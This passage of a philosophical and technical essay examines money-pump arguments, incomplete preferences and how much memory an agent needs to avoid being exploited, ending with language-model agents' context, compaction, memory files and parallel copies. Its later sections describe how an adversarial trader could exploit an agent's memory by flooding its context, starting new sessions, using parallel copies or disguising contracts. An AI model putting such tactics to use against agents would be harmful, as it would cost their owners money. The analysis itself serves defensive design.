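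### Safe behaviour without consistent preferences

In *On money pumps*, Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden asked what behaviour must be like to avoid loss. They defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a second requirement, maximal opportunism, under which the agent must also take every gain on offer. They proved that behaviour can satisfy both requirements without meeting any of the usual consistency conditions.

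Suppose an agent knows what offers are coming and lists every final holding it could reach. It crosses out any that is a worse version of another. If only A and B are left, it picks B, but if C is left too, it picks A. It then makes whatever trades lead to its choice. This agent never pays for something it could have had free, and it never passes up free money. But no ranking fits its choices, because whether it picks A or B depends on whether C is available.

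The agent also has to take its past choices into account. Suppose it has chosen A from A, B and C, and C becomes unavailable partway through the trades. An agent starting afresh with only A and B would pick B. If the agent switched to B whenever this happened, a trader could arrange the offers so that it paid for the change. It avoids this loss by sticking to A.

Cubitt and Sugden also present two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, restore an ordering of the options and the sure-thing principle (the rule that a choice between two gambles shouldn't depend on what happens in cases where both pay the same). The agent in the example takes every gain but has no ordering, so it must violate at least one of those conditions. Since it loses no money and misses no gains, anyone who wants to restore the ordering has to defend the extra conditions on other grounds.

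A similar worry prompted the online discussion *A confusion about preference orderings*. The person who started it had been reading Gustafsson and thought that separability amounts to assuming the agent has no memory. An agent with a memory could look at the whole tree, pick an ending in which it hasn't been money-pumped, and stick to that plan. Under separability, the agent can in fact remember everything, but some of its memories don't count as reasons. The complaint still applies, because an agent that may not act on what it remembers is no better protected than one with no memory.

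One contributor granted that the assumption is unrealistic and said that people still use expected-utility theory because nobody has produced a richer theory that everyone accepts. In its basic form, the theory covers single decisions with no past or future. To apply it to a whole life, we would have to treat each possible future of the agent's world as a single outcome, and no real agent could compare those outcomes. Another contributor thought that adding memory doesn't address the main question. Acyclic preferences are useful for describing systems that choose by predicting the effects of their actions, and even if a system avoids being exploited by the trader, we still have to decide whether to describe it that way. A third objected that a system can try to achieve things in the world while caring about whole histories, and that the pump arguments assume, without showing, that an ordering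 of outcomes is the right description.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the strongest version of the view that memory doesn't address the real problem, in a remark quoted in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014). Lewis was writing about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone with inconsistent degrees of belief. He noted that you can always refuse to deal with the bookmaker, but refusing doesn't remove the contradiction in your opinions that the bets reveal. If money pumps work in the same way, as Piper holds, a rule about past choices doesn't fix the real problem. But then anyone who makes the money-pump argument must explain what the contradiction is, and the prospect of losing money no longer explains it.

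### Sunk costs and arbitrary choices

Caring about sunk costs may be sensible for an agent with preferential gaps, although Gustafsson uses "sunk cost" as a reason to dismiss the past. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) analyses rational choice with incomplete preferences and finds that it accounts for several supposed errors, including the sunk-cost effect (the tendency to persist with something because one has paid for it). The article divides the theory of rational choice into two parts, one about preferences and one about how to implement them. An agent still needs a policy for choices that its preferences don't settle, and the article defends policies that are conservative or that make arbitrary choices consistently.

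Thornley's turned-down rule shows how such a policy could produce the sunk-cost effect. Suppose Ann can't rank an evening at the theatre against an evening at home, and a difference of $100 doesn't settle it. She buys a $100 ticket, turning down an evening at home with the $100 still in her pocket. When the evening comes, she still can't rank the two. If she stays in, she will be at home without the $100 she paid, which is worse than what she turned down, so the rule requires her to go. Her neighbour, who got his ticket for free, may go or stay at home, because staying would leave him no worse off than if he had refused the ticket.

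Ann hasn't acted against any preference, and her policy stops her from buying tickets week after week and then staying at home. But this defence fails if she catches flu and would now much rather stay in. Going anyway would then be the sunk cost fallacy, even if she had a preferential gap between going and staying in when she bought the ticket.

*Choices without preferences* gives a similar explanation of the endowment effect, the difference between buying and selling prices that Mandler also describes. Psychologists usually say that people weigh losses more heavily than gains when they evaluate their options. The article argues that people are instead conservative later, when they act on their preferences. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* doubted that such an explanation needs gaps in preferences. If not trading has benefits, such as less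 regret when a trade goes wrong, those benefits should also outweigh a small preference for the other item, so people with complete preferences would be reluctant to trade too. This is a serious rival explanation of what people do, but it doesn't affect whether Ann's policy is rational for someone who has a gap.

### Which objections apply to preferential gaps

The objection that a rule makes the agent act against its own preference applies only to circular preferences. Mr. S. has to refuse a contract he prefers to the one he holds. An agent with gaps in its preferences, but transitive strict preferences, never has to do this under the turned-down rule. Lewis's point about contradiction also seems to apply only to circular preferences, because an agent that fails to rank an egg and an album has not ranked them in two incompatible ways.

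The sunk-cost objection applies to both Mr. S. and the owner of the egg, but it is stronger against Mr. S. If it succeeds, he loses his only reason for going against his preference, so his refusal is irrational. For the owner, it shows at most that taking the egg minus a dollar would also have been rational, and keeping the album is rational either way. Gustafsson can still say that the owner shouldn't have swapped the egg, but an owner that reliably follows the rule can accept this and still never pay the dollar.

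Gustafsson's argument about the cost of adopting a plan may not apply to either agent. It assumes that the agent becomes resolute only after the trader arrives, and that we can attach a cost to this extra step. An agent that has followed its rule all along takes no such step. Even then, Mr. S. still faces the earlier complaint that he acts against his preferences, while the owner of the egg does not.

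## How much the agent must remember

How much an agent must remember to follow a rule against trading back to a rejected option depends on the rule and on the structure of the agent's preferences. The agent may need to remember nothing, remember one option, or keep a checklist of every available option.

### Trading without a record

A stateless agent's answer to an offer depends only on the offer and what the agent holds. We can check whether a trader can pump such an agent by drawing an arrow from option X to option Y whenever the agent, while holding X, would pay a small fee for Y. For Mr. S., the arrows form a cycle from A to C to B and back to A.

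If the arrows form a loop and the agent holds any option on it, the trader can lead the agent around the loop by making the offers in order. He can repeat this as often as he likes, because the agent's answers never change. The loop can be a single arrow from A to itself, if the agent would pay for another copy of what it already has.

If there is no loop, a path that follows the arrows from any option can't repeat itself, so it must end at an option that no arrow leaves. We put that option at the top of a list and cross it out. The remaining options still have no loop, so we can repeat this until every option is listed. An option joins the list only after everything its arrows point to, so every arrow points up the list. Each paid swap therefore moves the agent up this fixed ranking. The agent can never return to an option it has traded away, and with n options it makes at most n − 1 paid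 swaps.

This argument assumes that the agent's answers don't depend on how much money it has left. It also needs a small correction for free swaps, because an agent that is indifferent between two newspapers can exchange them repeatedly without losing anything. If we draw arrows for free swaps as well, the trader can pump the agent exactly when some loop contains at least one swap the agent would pay for. We also draw an arrow for any offer the agent decides by tossing a coin, since the trader can repeat the offer until the agent accepts.

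The limit of n − 1 swaps also depends on the number of options being finite. If there is always something better to buy, even an agent with a consistent ranking can keep paying forever. *Money-Pump Arguments* says that expected-utility maximizers avoid exploitation in an infinite series of offers, but only if they use foresight.

A stateless agent with circular preferences is therefore safe only if it refuses at least one trade that it would prefer to make, every time anyone offers it. Mr. S. could decide never to exchange B for A. A trader could then move him from A to C and from C to B, but no further, which is also where the no-worse-return rule would stop him. Unlike that rule, his policy also makes him refuse A when he starts with B, even though he has never held A and has no reason to fear a pump. He must refuse because a stateless agent can't tell whether it has already traded A away.

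The more trades an agent is willing to make, the more of them it has to give up. If it would exchange any of ten options for any other, there are ninety arrows, two for each pair of options. The two arrows between a pair form a loop, so the agent has to drop at least one from each pair. That makes at least forty-five in total, which is exactly the number a fixed ranking drops.

A modest coherence theorem therefore holds for stateless agents, despite the title of *There are no coherence theorems*. If no trader can pump the agent, a single ranking fits all its paid trades. But the ranking shows only which direction the agent trades in when it does pay to trade. For example, if an agent can't rank the egg and the album and won't pay to swap either for the other, its behavior fits a ranking with the egg higher and also one with the album higher.

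### When two histories need different records

Economists and computer scientists measure this kind of memory with automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each input may change the state, and the machine's response depends on the state and the input. In game theory, for example, a player who cooperates until the other player cheats and then never cooperates again needs two states, however long the game lasts.

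*Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) showed how to find the smallest automaton that can play a given strategy. The automaton needs one state for each different way the strategy continues from the positions the game could reach. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) proved a similar result for someone who reads through a list of options and picks one.

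Both results rest on the same test. Two histories can share a record exactly when the agent should respond the same way after both, whatever offers come next. Neither paper discusses rules against going back, so the counts below come from applying this test to the trading rules. We can measure the counts in bits, since a record of b bits can distinguish 2^b histories.

The test assumes that the agent accepts every trade that its preferences favour and its rule allows. An agent that refuses every trade needs no memory, and one that refuses some good trades can manage with less than the counted amount.

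### Records for the no-worse-return rule

Suppose that every swap costs a fee and that the agent can see what it holds now. The rule then forbids every return, so the agent only needs to remember which kinds of option it has held, not their prices.

In a single circle, where the agent trades only from one option to the next, it can work out which options it has already held by remembering only where it started. If Mr. S. started with A and now holds B, he must have held C on the way. He should go on trading until the next swap would take him back to his starting option, then stop.

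He needs at least this much memory. Suppose he holds B and the trader offers him A. If he started with A he must refuse, and if he started with B or C he may accept. If he accepts, the trader offers him C next, which he may take if he started with B but not if he started with C. The three possible starting points therefore need three different records. A circle of ten options needs ten, or about 3.3 bits. If the agent always starts with the same option, its designer can build in that starting point, and the agent needs no record. It refuses the one swap that would complete the circle, as the stateless Mr. S. did when he ruled out exchanging B for A.

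Remembering only the starting option is no longer enough when the agent can take shortcuts. Take a collector who can't rank any two of ten keepsakes, and who accepts every swap that the no-worse-return rule allows. If the collector remembers only the first keepsake, a trader can swap the collector back and forth between two of the others, charging a fee each time. The collector has to remember the whole set of past holdings. Suppose two histories left the same record, but the collector had held the silver thimble in only one of them. When the trader offers the thimble, the collector should refuse after that history and accept after the other, but can't tell which one happened.

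If the collector always starts with the same keepsake and can see the current one, there are eight others to keep track of. That gives 2^8 = 256 possible records, so the collector needs eight bits of memory. If the starting keepsake can vary, there are nine others and the record takes nine bits.

The machine needs more states if it also has to track its present holding. It begins in one state, holding its original option. After that it can hold any of the other n − 1 options, and each of the remaining n − 2 may or may not be among its past holdings. The total is 1 + (n − 1) × 2^(n−2), which is 5 for three options and 2,305 for ten. Telling 2,305 states apart takes a little over 11 bits. A machine that only has to answer "accept" or "refuse" doesn't need to track which option it holds, because the rule treats present and past holdings alike, so 512 states are enough for ten options.

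A result on data streams gives the same kind of count. Géraud, Lombard-Platet and Naccache (2019) show in *Quotient Hash Tables* that a program needs U bits of memory to report every repeat in an endless series of symbols, where U is the number of possible symbols. The program might have seen any of 2^U sets of symbols, and it must be able to represent each of them. An agent that must never buy back anything it has held faces the same problem, but it needs to store one or two fewer bits because it knows its starting point and can see what it holds.

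The memory required is small. Each extra option doubles the number of states but adds only one bit to the record, so a hundred freely tradable options need 98 bits from a fixed start, about as much as a twelve-letter word in ordinary computer text. Jones could divide her thirty pints of ice cream among three flavours in 496 ways, and a checklist of all of them would fit into 62 bytes.

The record grows somewhat if the trader sometimes hands money back. The no-worse-return rule allows the agent to return to a contract on better terms than before, so the agent has to remember the best terms on which it held each one. With a hundred possible prices, each contract's entry has 101 possible values, including one for a contract the agent has never held. The record for ten contracts therefore takes at most 67 bits.

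### Records for the turned-down rule

The turned-down rule covers refusals as well as past holdings, so it might seem to need a longer record. But if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it can throw most of the record away. Suppose it follows the rule one offer at a time, as in the earlier proof. It can then delete an option Y from the list of what it has turned down in either of these cases:

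- It has also turned down something it prefers to Y. Anything worse than Y is worse than that option too, so the rule forbids it anyway.
- It prefers its present holding to Y. It would then refuse anything worse than Y in any case, because it likes its holding better. If it later gives up the holding, the holding joins the list and rules out the same options.

As we saw earlier, an agent that trades this way never prefers an option it has rejected to the one it holds. The agent therefore can't rank any option left on the list against its present holding or against any other option on the list. Let w be the size of the largest set of options in which the agent can't rank any two, counting options it is indifferent between as one. The holding and the list together contain at most w options, so the list has at most w − 1 entries.

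With complete preferences w is 1, and the agent needs no record. This formalizes the point that an agent with a utility function can escape the pump without a memory. The owner of the egg and the album can always rank two prices for the same thing, so its w is 2 however many prices the trader invents, and it needs at most one entry. After the agent swaps the egg for the album, that entry records the egg and the price at which the agent could have kept it.

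In general, the limit of w − 1 can't be lower. Suppose an agent holds one of ten unranked keepsakes and has refused to swap it for some of the others, even for free. A trader now offers to swap it for any of the other nine for a dollar. The agent must refuse the keepsakes it turned down before but may accept the rest, so it has to remember which ones it refused, and there may be as many as nine.

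Prices don't add much to the memory the agent needs. Suppose there are ten keepsakes, each available at ten prices, and the agent can't compare different keepsakes whatever their prices. For each of the nine keepsakes it doesn't hold, it records the lowest price it has turned down, or that it has never turned that keepsake down. That makes 11^9 possible records, which take just over 31 bits to store. Keeping a separate mark for each of the hundred combinations of keepsake and price would take 100 bits.

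Without transitivity, the agent can't prune its list of rejected options so freely. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it has turned down both A and B, it must refuse C because it prefers B to C. If it had deleted B because it prefers A, nothing left on the list would rule out C.

Two other policies for agents with gaps need even less memory. Under the status-quo rule, the agent makes no unranked swaps, so it has nothing to record. A resolute agent can choose its final option and remember only that, but it must know every offer in advance to make the choice. Storing the choice takes 3.3 bits for ten options.

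### Remembering only the recent past

An agent could also keep a list of the last k options it gave up, deleting the oldest entry whenever it adds a new one. If a trader leads the agent through a cycle of m options and then offers the first one again, the agent will have given up that option m − 1 swaps ago, so the option is still on the list only if k is at least m − 1.

Mr. S. therefore has to remember two contracts. If he remembers only one, then when he holds B he remembers giving up C but not A, and he buys A back. This repeats every round, so a list that is one entry too short doesn't limit his losses at all. In a circle of a hundred options at $20 a swap, an agent that remembers the last 99 options it gave up will stop after paying $1,980, while one that remembers the last 98 will pay $2,000 a round for as long as the trader continues. If the agent's preferences contain several circles,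 the list has to be long enough for the longest one, because the trader chooses which circle to use.

Game theorists call this kind of limit bounded recall. Ben-Porath describes a measure, due to Lehrer, that rates a strategy by how far back it has to remember rather than by how many states it needs. A strategy that needs few states may still need unlimited recall. An agent that must never buy A twice needs only two states, "has held A" and "has not", but no fixed-length list of recent swaps is long enough if the trader can get the agent to make any number of other swaps first. In a circle of a hundred options, storing the starting point takes seven bits, whereas a list of 99 names at seven bits each takes 693.

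What pushes an entry off the list also matters. If only swaps do, a list that is long enough will remain so, because refusals leave it unchanged. If refused offers also take up space, as they do in a language model's context, the trader can keep making offers the agent will refuse until the one entry that protects the agent is gone.

Programmers have used short lists of this kind since the 1980s in tabu search, a method for finding good solutions to problems such as timetabling. The program moves from one solution to a similar one, and accepts a worse solution when it can't find a better one nearby. Without a list, it would often return to the solution it had just left, so it records recent solutions or changes and avoids revisiting the solutions or reversing the changes. Complete solutions take up a lot of memory, so many versions store only features of them. A trading agent could do the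 same by remembering "a full professorship" without the rest of the contract, but it would then sometimes refuse a contract it has never held.

Choosing the length of the list is a practical problem in tabu search too. *The Reactive Tabu Search* (1994) describes a program that checks whether it has returned to an earlier solution and adjusts the length of its list when solutions repeat. If they repeat too often, it makes a series of random moves to escape. The paper compares this method with fixed lists and with a "strict" version that, like the exact no-return rule, forbids every repetition.

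The comparison with trading is only partly apt, because a search program that goes in a circle just loses some time, and nobody is trying to keep it there. An agent that lengthened its list after each circle would pay for that circle first, and it could notice the circle only if it also kept a longer record. A trader who knew the method would wait until the list stopped changing length and then use a longer circle.

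### Records that make mistakes

A checklist with one bit for each option is practical only if there aren't too many options. A dean who writes his own contracts has a huge number to choose from. Suppose there are a trillion possible kinds of contract, and the agent expects to hold a thousand of them. The checklist would take 125 gigabytes, while a list of the contracts the agent has held would take about 40 bits for each, or 5 kilobytes in all.

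A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970, takes less space than either. It starts as a row of zeros. When the agent acquires a contract, several fixed formulas (called hash functions) each turn the contract's description into a position in the row, and the agent changes those positions to ones. When someone later offers a contract, the agent works out its positions in the same way. If any of them still holds a zero, the agent has certainly never held that contract. If all of them hold ones, it probably has, although other contracts may have set those ones.

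For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the filter needs about 9.6 bits for each contract held, however long the descriptions are, so a thousand contracts take 1.2 kilobytes. For our ten keepsakes, a plain checklist is better because it needs only ten bits and makes no mistakes.

The filter suits this job because it always detects a contract the agent has held, so a trader can't sell one back. Its only mistakes are refusals of contracts that the agent could safely have accepted. Such a mistake would make Mr. S. miss a job he would rather have. If an agent has a preferential gap between its holding and the offer, a mistaken refusal doesn't go against its preferences, although it may make the agent miss a better offer later.

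The filter gives more false alarms as it fills up. One built for a thousand contracts with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 16 per cent of new contracts once the agent has held two thousand, and about 83 per cent once it has held five thousand. As Géraud and colleagues note, the rate approaches 100 per cent in an endless stream. The agent then refuses every new contract, which is safe but leaves it with whatever it already holds.

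A filter that discards old entries avoids this, but it misses repeats, which is the more harmful mistake. In the *Quotient Hash Tables* design, the program stores a short fingerprint of each item in one row of a table, and when the row is full it overwrites an old fingerprint at random. Suppose each row has room for four fingerprints and there are 256 different ones. If the items come at random from a very large range, the false-alarm rate settles at 4/256, or 1.6 per cent, and the rate of missed repeats settles at 98.4 per cent. In the long run, the program raises an alarm for 1.6 per cent of new items and 1.6 per cent of repeats, so an alarm is no evidence of a repeat. The program would still catch a repeat that came soon after the original, but a trader could avoid detection by waiting.

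None of these filters determines which contracts count as the same option. Two descriptions that differ by a penny or a comma usually map to quite different positions in the filter, so a filter that stores contracts word for word enforces only the exact no-return rule. The agent first has to identify each contract's kind, ignoring details such as the fee and the colour of the paper, and store the kind instead.

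### Counting payments

The smallest record that limits the loss is a count of how often the agent has paid, with no record of what it has held. If the agent stops after c paid swaps and no swap costs more than f, it loses at most c × f. The count can take c + 1 values, so a limit of nine swaps requires 3.3 bits.

In a single circle of n options, a limit of n − 1 swaps has the same effect as the no-worse-return rule. The table compares the records for a circle of a hundred options at $20 a swap, when the agent may start at any option.

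| Record besides the present holding | Size | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | No limit |
| Starting option | 7 bits | $1,980 |
| Counter that stops at 99 paid swaps | 7 bits | $1,980 |
| Checklist of past holdings | 99 bits | $1,980 |
| List of the last 99 options given up | 693 bits | $1,980 |
| List of the last 98 options given up | 686 bits | No limit |

A counter does worse when the agent's preferences contain shorter circles. If the agent with the limit of 99 also has a circle of three among its hundred options, a trader can lead it round that circle thirty-three times and leave it with its original contract and $1,980 less. Under the no-worse-return rule, the agent would pay $40 and stop. The counter includes every swap, whether it leads back to the start or somewhere new, so good purchases also use up the allowance.

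An agent that tolerates some randomness needs only one bit of memory, which records whether it has stopped trading for good. After each paid swap, it sets the bit with probability 1/c. It therefore makes c paid swaps on average before it stops, though it may make many more. The bit has to be permanent. A stateless agent that refused each offer with some probability would gain nothing, because the trader would repeat the offer.

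The agent can use its money as a counter instead of keeping a separate record. If it has $1,000 and refuses to pay for any swap once it has less than $900, it can lose at most $100 plus one fee. This works because its answers now depend on how much money it has, contrary to the assumption behind the arrows. The limit fails if the agent also gets money from elsewhere, since an agent with a monthly salary would start paying the trader again every month.

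### Noticing a circle afterwards

Detecting that an agent has gone in a circle takes much less memory than preventing it. If there are n − 1 options and an agent has bought n times, it must have bought at least one option twice. Suppose an auditor reads the list of purchases once, in order, and only has to name one option that occurs more than once. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery* (2011) reports that this takes on the order of (log n)² bits of memory, and that an auditor who may read the list several times needs only on the order of log n. Both methods have a small chance of failing. For a thousand options, (log n)² is about 100, though the formula leaves out a constant factor, while catching every return takes roughly a thousand bits.

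The auditor can do even better if the agent has cycled through the options many times. *Tight Bounds for Lp Samplers, Finding Duplicates in Streams, and Related Problems* (2010) points out that a randomly chosen purchase will be repeated later unless it was the last purchase of that option, and each option has only one last purchase. If there are twice as many purchases as options, at least half of the purchases will be repeated. An auditor who picks four purchases at random and watches for repeats will therefore find at least one with a probability of at least 15/16.

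The proofs that an agent can't manage with less memory treat its record as a message it passes from its earlier trades to its later ones. *Optimal lower bounds for universal relation, samplers, and finding duplicates* (2017) starts from a problem in which one person must send another a single message with enough information to find a place where their data differ. A program that found duplicates with very little memory would solve that problem with a shorter message than the problem requires, because the first person could run the program on half the data and send the contents of its memory to the second.

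This kind of auditor can tell the agent's owner that something is wrong only after the agent has paid. With a thousand options and $20 a swap, two thousand purchases cost $40,000. The auditor also needs to find only one repeat in a list that must contain some, while an agent that wants to keep its money has to recognise whichever option the trader offers next.

### What a small memory does to choices

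Salant's results connect the size of a memory with the order effects described earlier. His chooser reads through a list, such as flights on a screen, and may pick anything on it. To find the best of n flights whatever their order, the chooser must remember the best one so far. This takes n − 1 states, one for each flight except the best, which the chooser can book at once. A trading agent with a ranking doesn't need these states because it already holds the best option so far.

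Salant proves that under any rule with fewer than n − 1 states, the choice depends on the order of the list. The simplest rule has a single state and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. He mentions a 1981 internal study by American Airlines in which travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53 per cent of the time.

He also proves that a rule needs more than n − 1 states if it ignores order but doesn't fit any ranking. Suppose Mr. S., whose preferences are circular, reads a list of jobs. He follows his circle when the list contains two different jobs and takes A when it contains all three. Once he has seen both A and B, he can stop and take A. Before that, he has to distinguish five situations: he has seen nothing, only A, only C, B with or without C, or both A and C. He therefore needs five states to make his choices independent of order, while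 someone who ranks the three jobs needs two.

Salant shows that if options come at random and the list may end at any moment, a chooser with K memory states does best to compare K − 1 selected options properly and accept any other option only if it passes a threshold, which rises as better options turn up. A chooser who already has something in hand will therefore pass over slightly better options, except at the end of the list. This looks like status quo bias, but the chooser has complete preferences and is only saving memory. Saving memory is thus another explanation for behaviour that Mandler traces to incomplete preferences. However, Salant's policy assumes that options come at random, and a trader who picks the order could exploit its thresholds.

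People seem to find states hard to keep track of. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, had subjects choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. The best procedure required them to track several states, and most subjects used simpler procedures with fewer, which often earned them less. When a computer tracked and organised past events for them, they switched to the most complex, optimal procedures. Their difficulty was evidently in keeping the record rather than in applying the complicated rule. A trading agent could likewise rely on an external ledger, provided that it consults the ledger before every trade and the trader can't alter the entries.

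## What a language-model agent can carry from one trade to the next

A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it continues a text, stay the same from one call to the next. If the model gives up contract A in one call, it can take this into account in the next call only if the text it receives mentions the trade.

A model that receives only the current offer and its present holding is a stateless agent, so it can't follow the no-worse-return rule or the turned-down rule. An agent built around the same model can follow either rule if its program keeps a record of the past that lasts as long as the agent's holdings, covers every copy of the agent and is out of the trader's reach. The program must also either show the model this record or check each trade against the record itself.

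According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, the service is stateless, so a program normally sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI's *conversation state* describes requests to OpenAI's models in the same way. Both companies can also store the conversation for the programmer, but the model still learns about earlier trades by reading about them. The context window, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), limits how much the model can read at once.

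Suppose a language-model agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and its instructions contain the no-worse-return rule. It swaps A for C and then C for B, both for free. After it has worked on other things for a few weeks, the dean offers it contract A in exchange for B and a $20 fee, so accepting would leave it with A−. If the agent could still read the whole conversation, it would see that it once held A and would refuse. The table shows what happens if the first swap has dropped out of its context.

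| Where the agent's information is | What the model can find out | Its answer to the third offer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent part of the conversation | It gave up C for B | Accepts |
| Summary of the conversation | Whatever the summary kept | Accepts, unless the summary lists A |
| Notes or a database | It gave up A and then C | Refuses, if it recorded the first swap and looks it up |
| Present holding | It holds B | Accepts |
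| Bank balance | How much money it has left | Accepts, until it has spent its allowance |
| Weights | Nothing about past trades | Refuses only if training taught it never to swap B for A |

### The conversation

A complete conversation supports every version of the rule, including the turned-down rule, because it contains the refusals as well as the swaps. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists four models with context windows of between 400,000 and about a million tokens, and a million tokens is enough for 2,000 offers if each offer and its answer take up 500. But the model has to find the one swap that matters in all that text, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that response quality falls as a conversation grows.

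The rule has to stay in the text too. OpenAI lets a programmer put instructions in a separate field that applies only to the request containing it. If the programmer puts the no-worse-return rule there once and doesn't repeat it, the model's input at the next offer will still include contract A, but not the rule against buying A back.

When a conversation gets too long, the simplest solution is to drop the oldest part. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* mentions chat interfaces that do this on a "first in, first out" basis. The dean can then push the first swap out of the agent's context by making offers he knows the agent will refuse.

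Programs can also remove material by type. A tool is a function that the program runs when the model calls it, such as "list today's offers" or "swap A for C". Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that clears old tool results once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, keeping only the three most recent by default. The model still has access to its tool calls and their inputs. If it named both contracts each time it made a swap, it can still work out what it has held. But if it read an offer through a tool and refused it by moving on, the remaining text shows only that it looked at some offers, not what they were. The model can therefore follow the no-worse-return rule but not the turned-down rule, unless the programmer exempts the tool that lists the offers from clearing.

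An agent can keep a short record in its context window by copying it into every reply. If each reply ends with a list of the contracts the agent has held, there is always a recent copy in the window. However, the agent must copy the list correctly every time. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving out contract A in each reply, and never restores it, the chance that A is still on the list after a thousand replies is about 37 per cent.

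### Summaries

Most long-running agents use compaction. When the conversation reaches a certain length, the model writes a summary and continues from that instead of the full text. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, this happens by default at 150,000 tokens, enough for 300 offers at 500 tokens each. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information the summary omits does not reach the model in later steps of the session.

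Our agent needs the summary to preserve both the rule and the fact that it once held A. If the summary omits that fact, the agent will apply the rule to an incomplete list and accept A−. If the summary omits the rule, the agent will accept A− despite knowing that it once held A, because it prefers A− to B.

A summary can easily omit either one. Anthropic's default prompt tells the model to write down "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and our agent's state is that it holds B. Salle and colleagues gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. The losses accumulate because each summary builds on the previous one.

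The same researchers found that summaries of real coding sessions lost 37 per cent of the users' instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6 per cent of their descriptions of what to build. They suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. They studied instructions, not records of trades, but a record of a contract that the agent refused weeks ago seems just as easy to lose, because the contract isn't among the agent's holdings and the agent can go on trading without the record.

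Some models are much better than others at keeping rules in their summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, so later models may do better still. A better prompt helps only somewhat. Salle and colleagues' prompt already asked for constraints that should persist. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of shortening conversations and found that they kept an average of only 17 per cent of users' standing instructions. A prompt that specifically asked for such instructions raised the figure, but it stayed below 40 per cent in ordinary chats.

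With Anthropic's service, the programmer can at least read the summary and see whether it lists contract A. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read, so the programmer would have to question the model afterwards to find out whether the item kept the information about A.

### Notes and databases

Anthropic advises putting information that must survive a summary into separate memory files. With its *Memory tool*, the model outputs commands to create, read, edit or delete files, and the programmer's application carries them out. The files last from one session to the next if the application keeps using the same storage. A database that the agent can read and write would work similarly.

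*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes working context, which lets an agent resume a task, from episodic records of its past decisions and their outcomes. A note that the agent holds B and is waiting for an offer would let it resume trading, but the agent would need an episodic record to know that it gave up A.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Any of these steps can go wrong:

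- **Writing.** The agent should record each swap as it happens, because its context may disappear before it gets another chance. Under the turned-down rule it must also record each refusal, even though nothing has changed in its holdings.
- **Managing.** The model can delete its own notes. Anthropic suggests a prompt that tells it to keep them organised and lets it delete files that are no longer relevant, and an old refusal will look irrelevant until the dean comes back. Anthropic also suggests that applications periodically delete files that nobody has opened for a long time. That would give every ban an expiry date, and the dean could simply wait.
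- **Reading.** Anthropic's service automatically tells the model to look at its memory before it starts a task. The rule requires it to look before every trade. If a file is longer than 16,000 characters, the model may also have to ask for the rest of it.

An agent that does all this can follow any version of the rule, even after its context has gone.

### Present holdings, bank balances and weights

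An agent with preferential gaps can follow the status-quo rule, which requires it to know only what it holds now. That rule can't protect our agent with circular preferences, because that agent does prefer A− to B.

An agent with circular preferences can at least limit its losses by refusing to pay once its bank balance falls below a set amount. The program should get the balance from the bank before each trade, because the figure in an old summary may be out of date.

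A model's weights can hold a fixed ranking. If a developer trained the model never to swap B for A, it would refuse the dean's third offer even with no record of the first. Every copy of the model would follow this policy in every session, whereas a record kept in one conversation wouldn't carry over to others.

Some systems do change while people use them. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that learn during use, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) includes methods for editing a model or adding memory modules to it. Such a system could in principle store the fact that it gave up A. Its developer would then have to test whether it had stored it, because nobody can look up a trade in the weights as they could in a file.

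### New sessions and parallel copies

An agent can have a correct rule and a good memory and still lose money if its record covers only one conversation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of the programming agent Claude Code starts with a fresh context window, and only written instructions and the agent's own notes carry over. If our agent works like this and keeps no notes, the dean can end the session after the second swap instead of waiting for the context to fill up. When he starts another session, the agent will still hold B but won't know that it had A.

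The record should therefore last as long as the holdings. Forgetting the previous session would do no harm if every session began with a new contract A, but if contracts carry over, the record has to carry over too. It should also be tied to the account that holds the contracts rather than to the trading partner, because otherwise the dean could get around it by returning under another name or sending a colleague.

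Some storage services don't keep data nearly that long. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, but it also offers conversation records that last longer. In Anthropic's trial service for storing conversations, a conversation expires five minutes after its last request. A programmer who uses such a service for trading should keep a separate copy.

Parallel copies cause a similar problem. Suppose three copies of the agent trade from the same account. The first swaps A for C, the second swaps C for B, and the third swaps B for A−. Each copy has made only one swap and, by its own record, has followed the rule, because it hasn't bought back anything it remembers holding. But the account now has the contract it started with and $20 less.

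The copies need a shared, up-to-date ledger. If the third copy checks the ledger before the first copy's swap is recorded, it will find no mention of A. The program should therefore complete and record each trade in a single step, and handle one trade at a time. A spending limit also has to cover the whole account, because if each of the three copies could lose $120, the account could lose $360.

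Copies that follow the status-quo rule don't need a shared ledger if they all have the same transitive strict preferences. Each swap then leaves the account with something they all prefer to what it had before.

### Disguised contracts and altered records

A ledger can't protect an agent that doesn't recognise contract A. A program that compares exact wording will miss the copy that the dean retyped on blue paper and called contract D. A language model is more likely to recognise that the two documents describe the same job, but a clever description could mislead it too.

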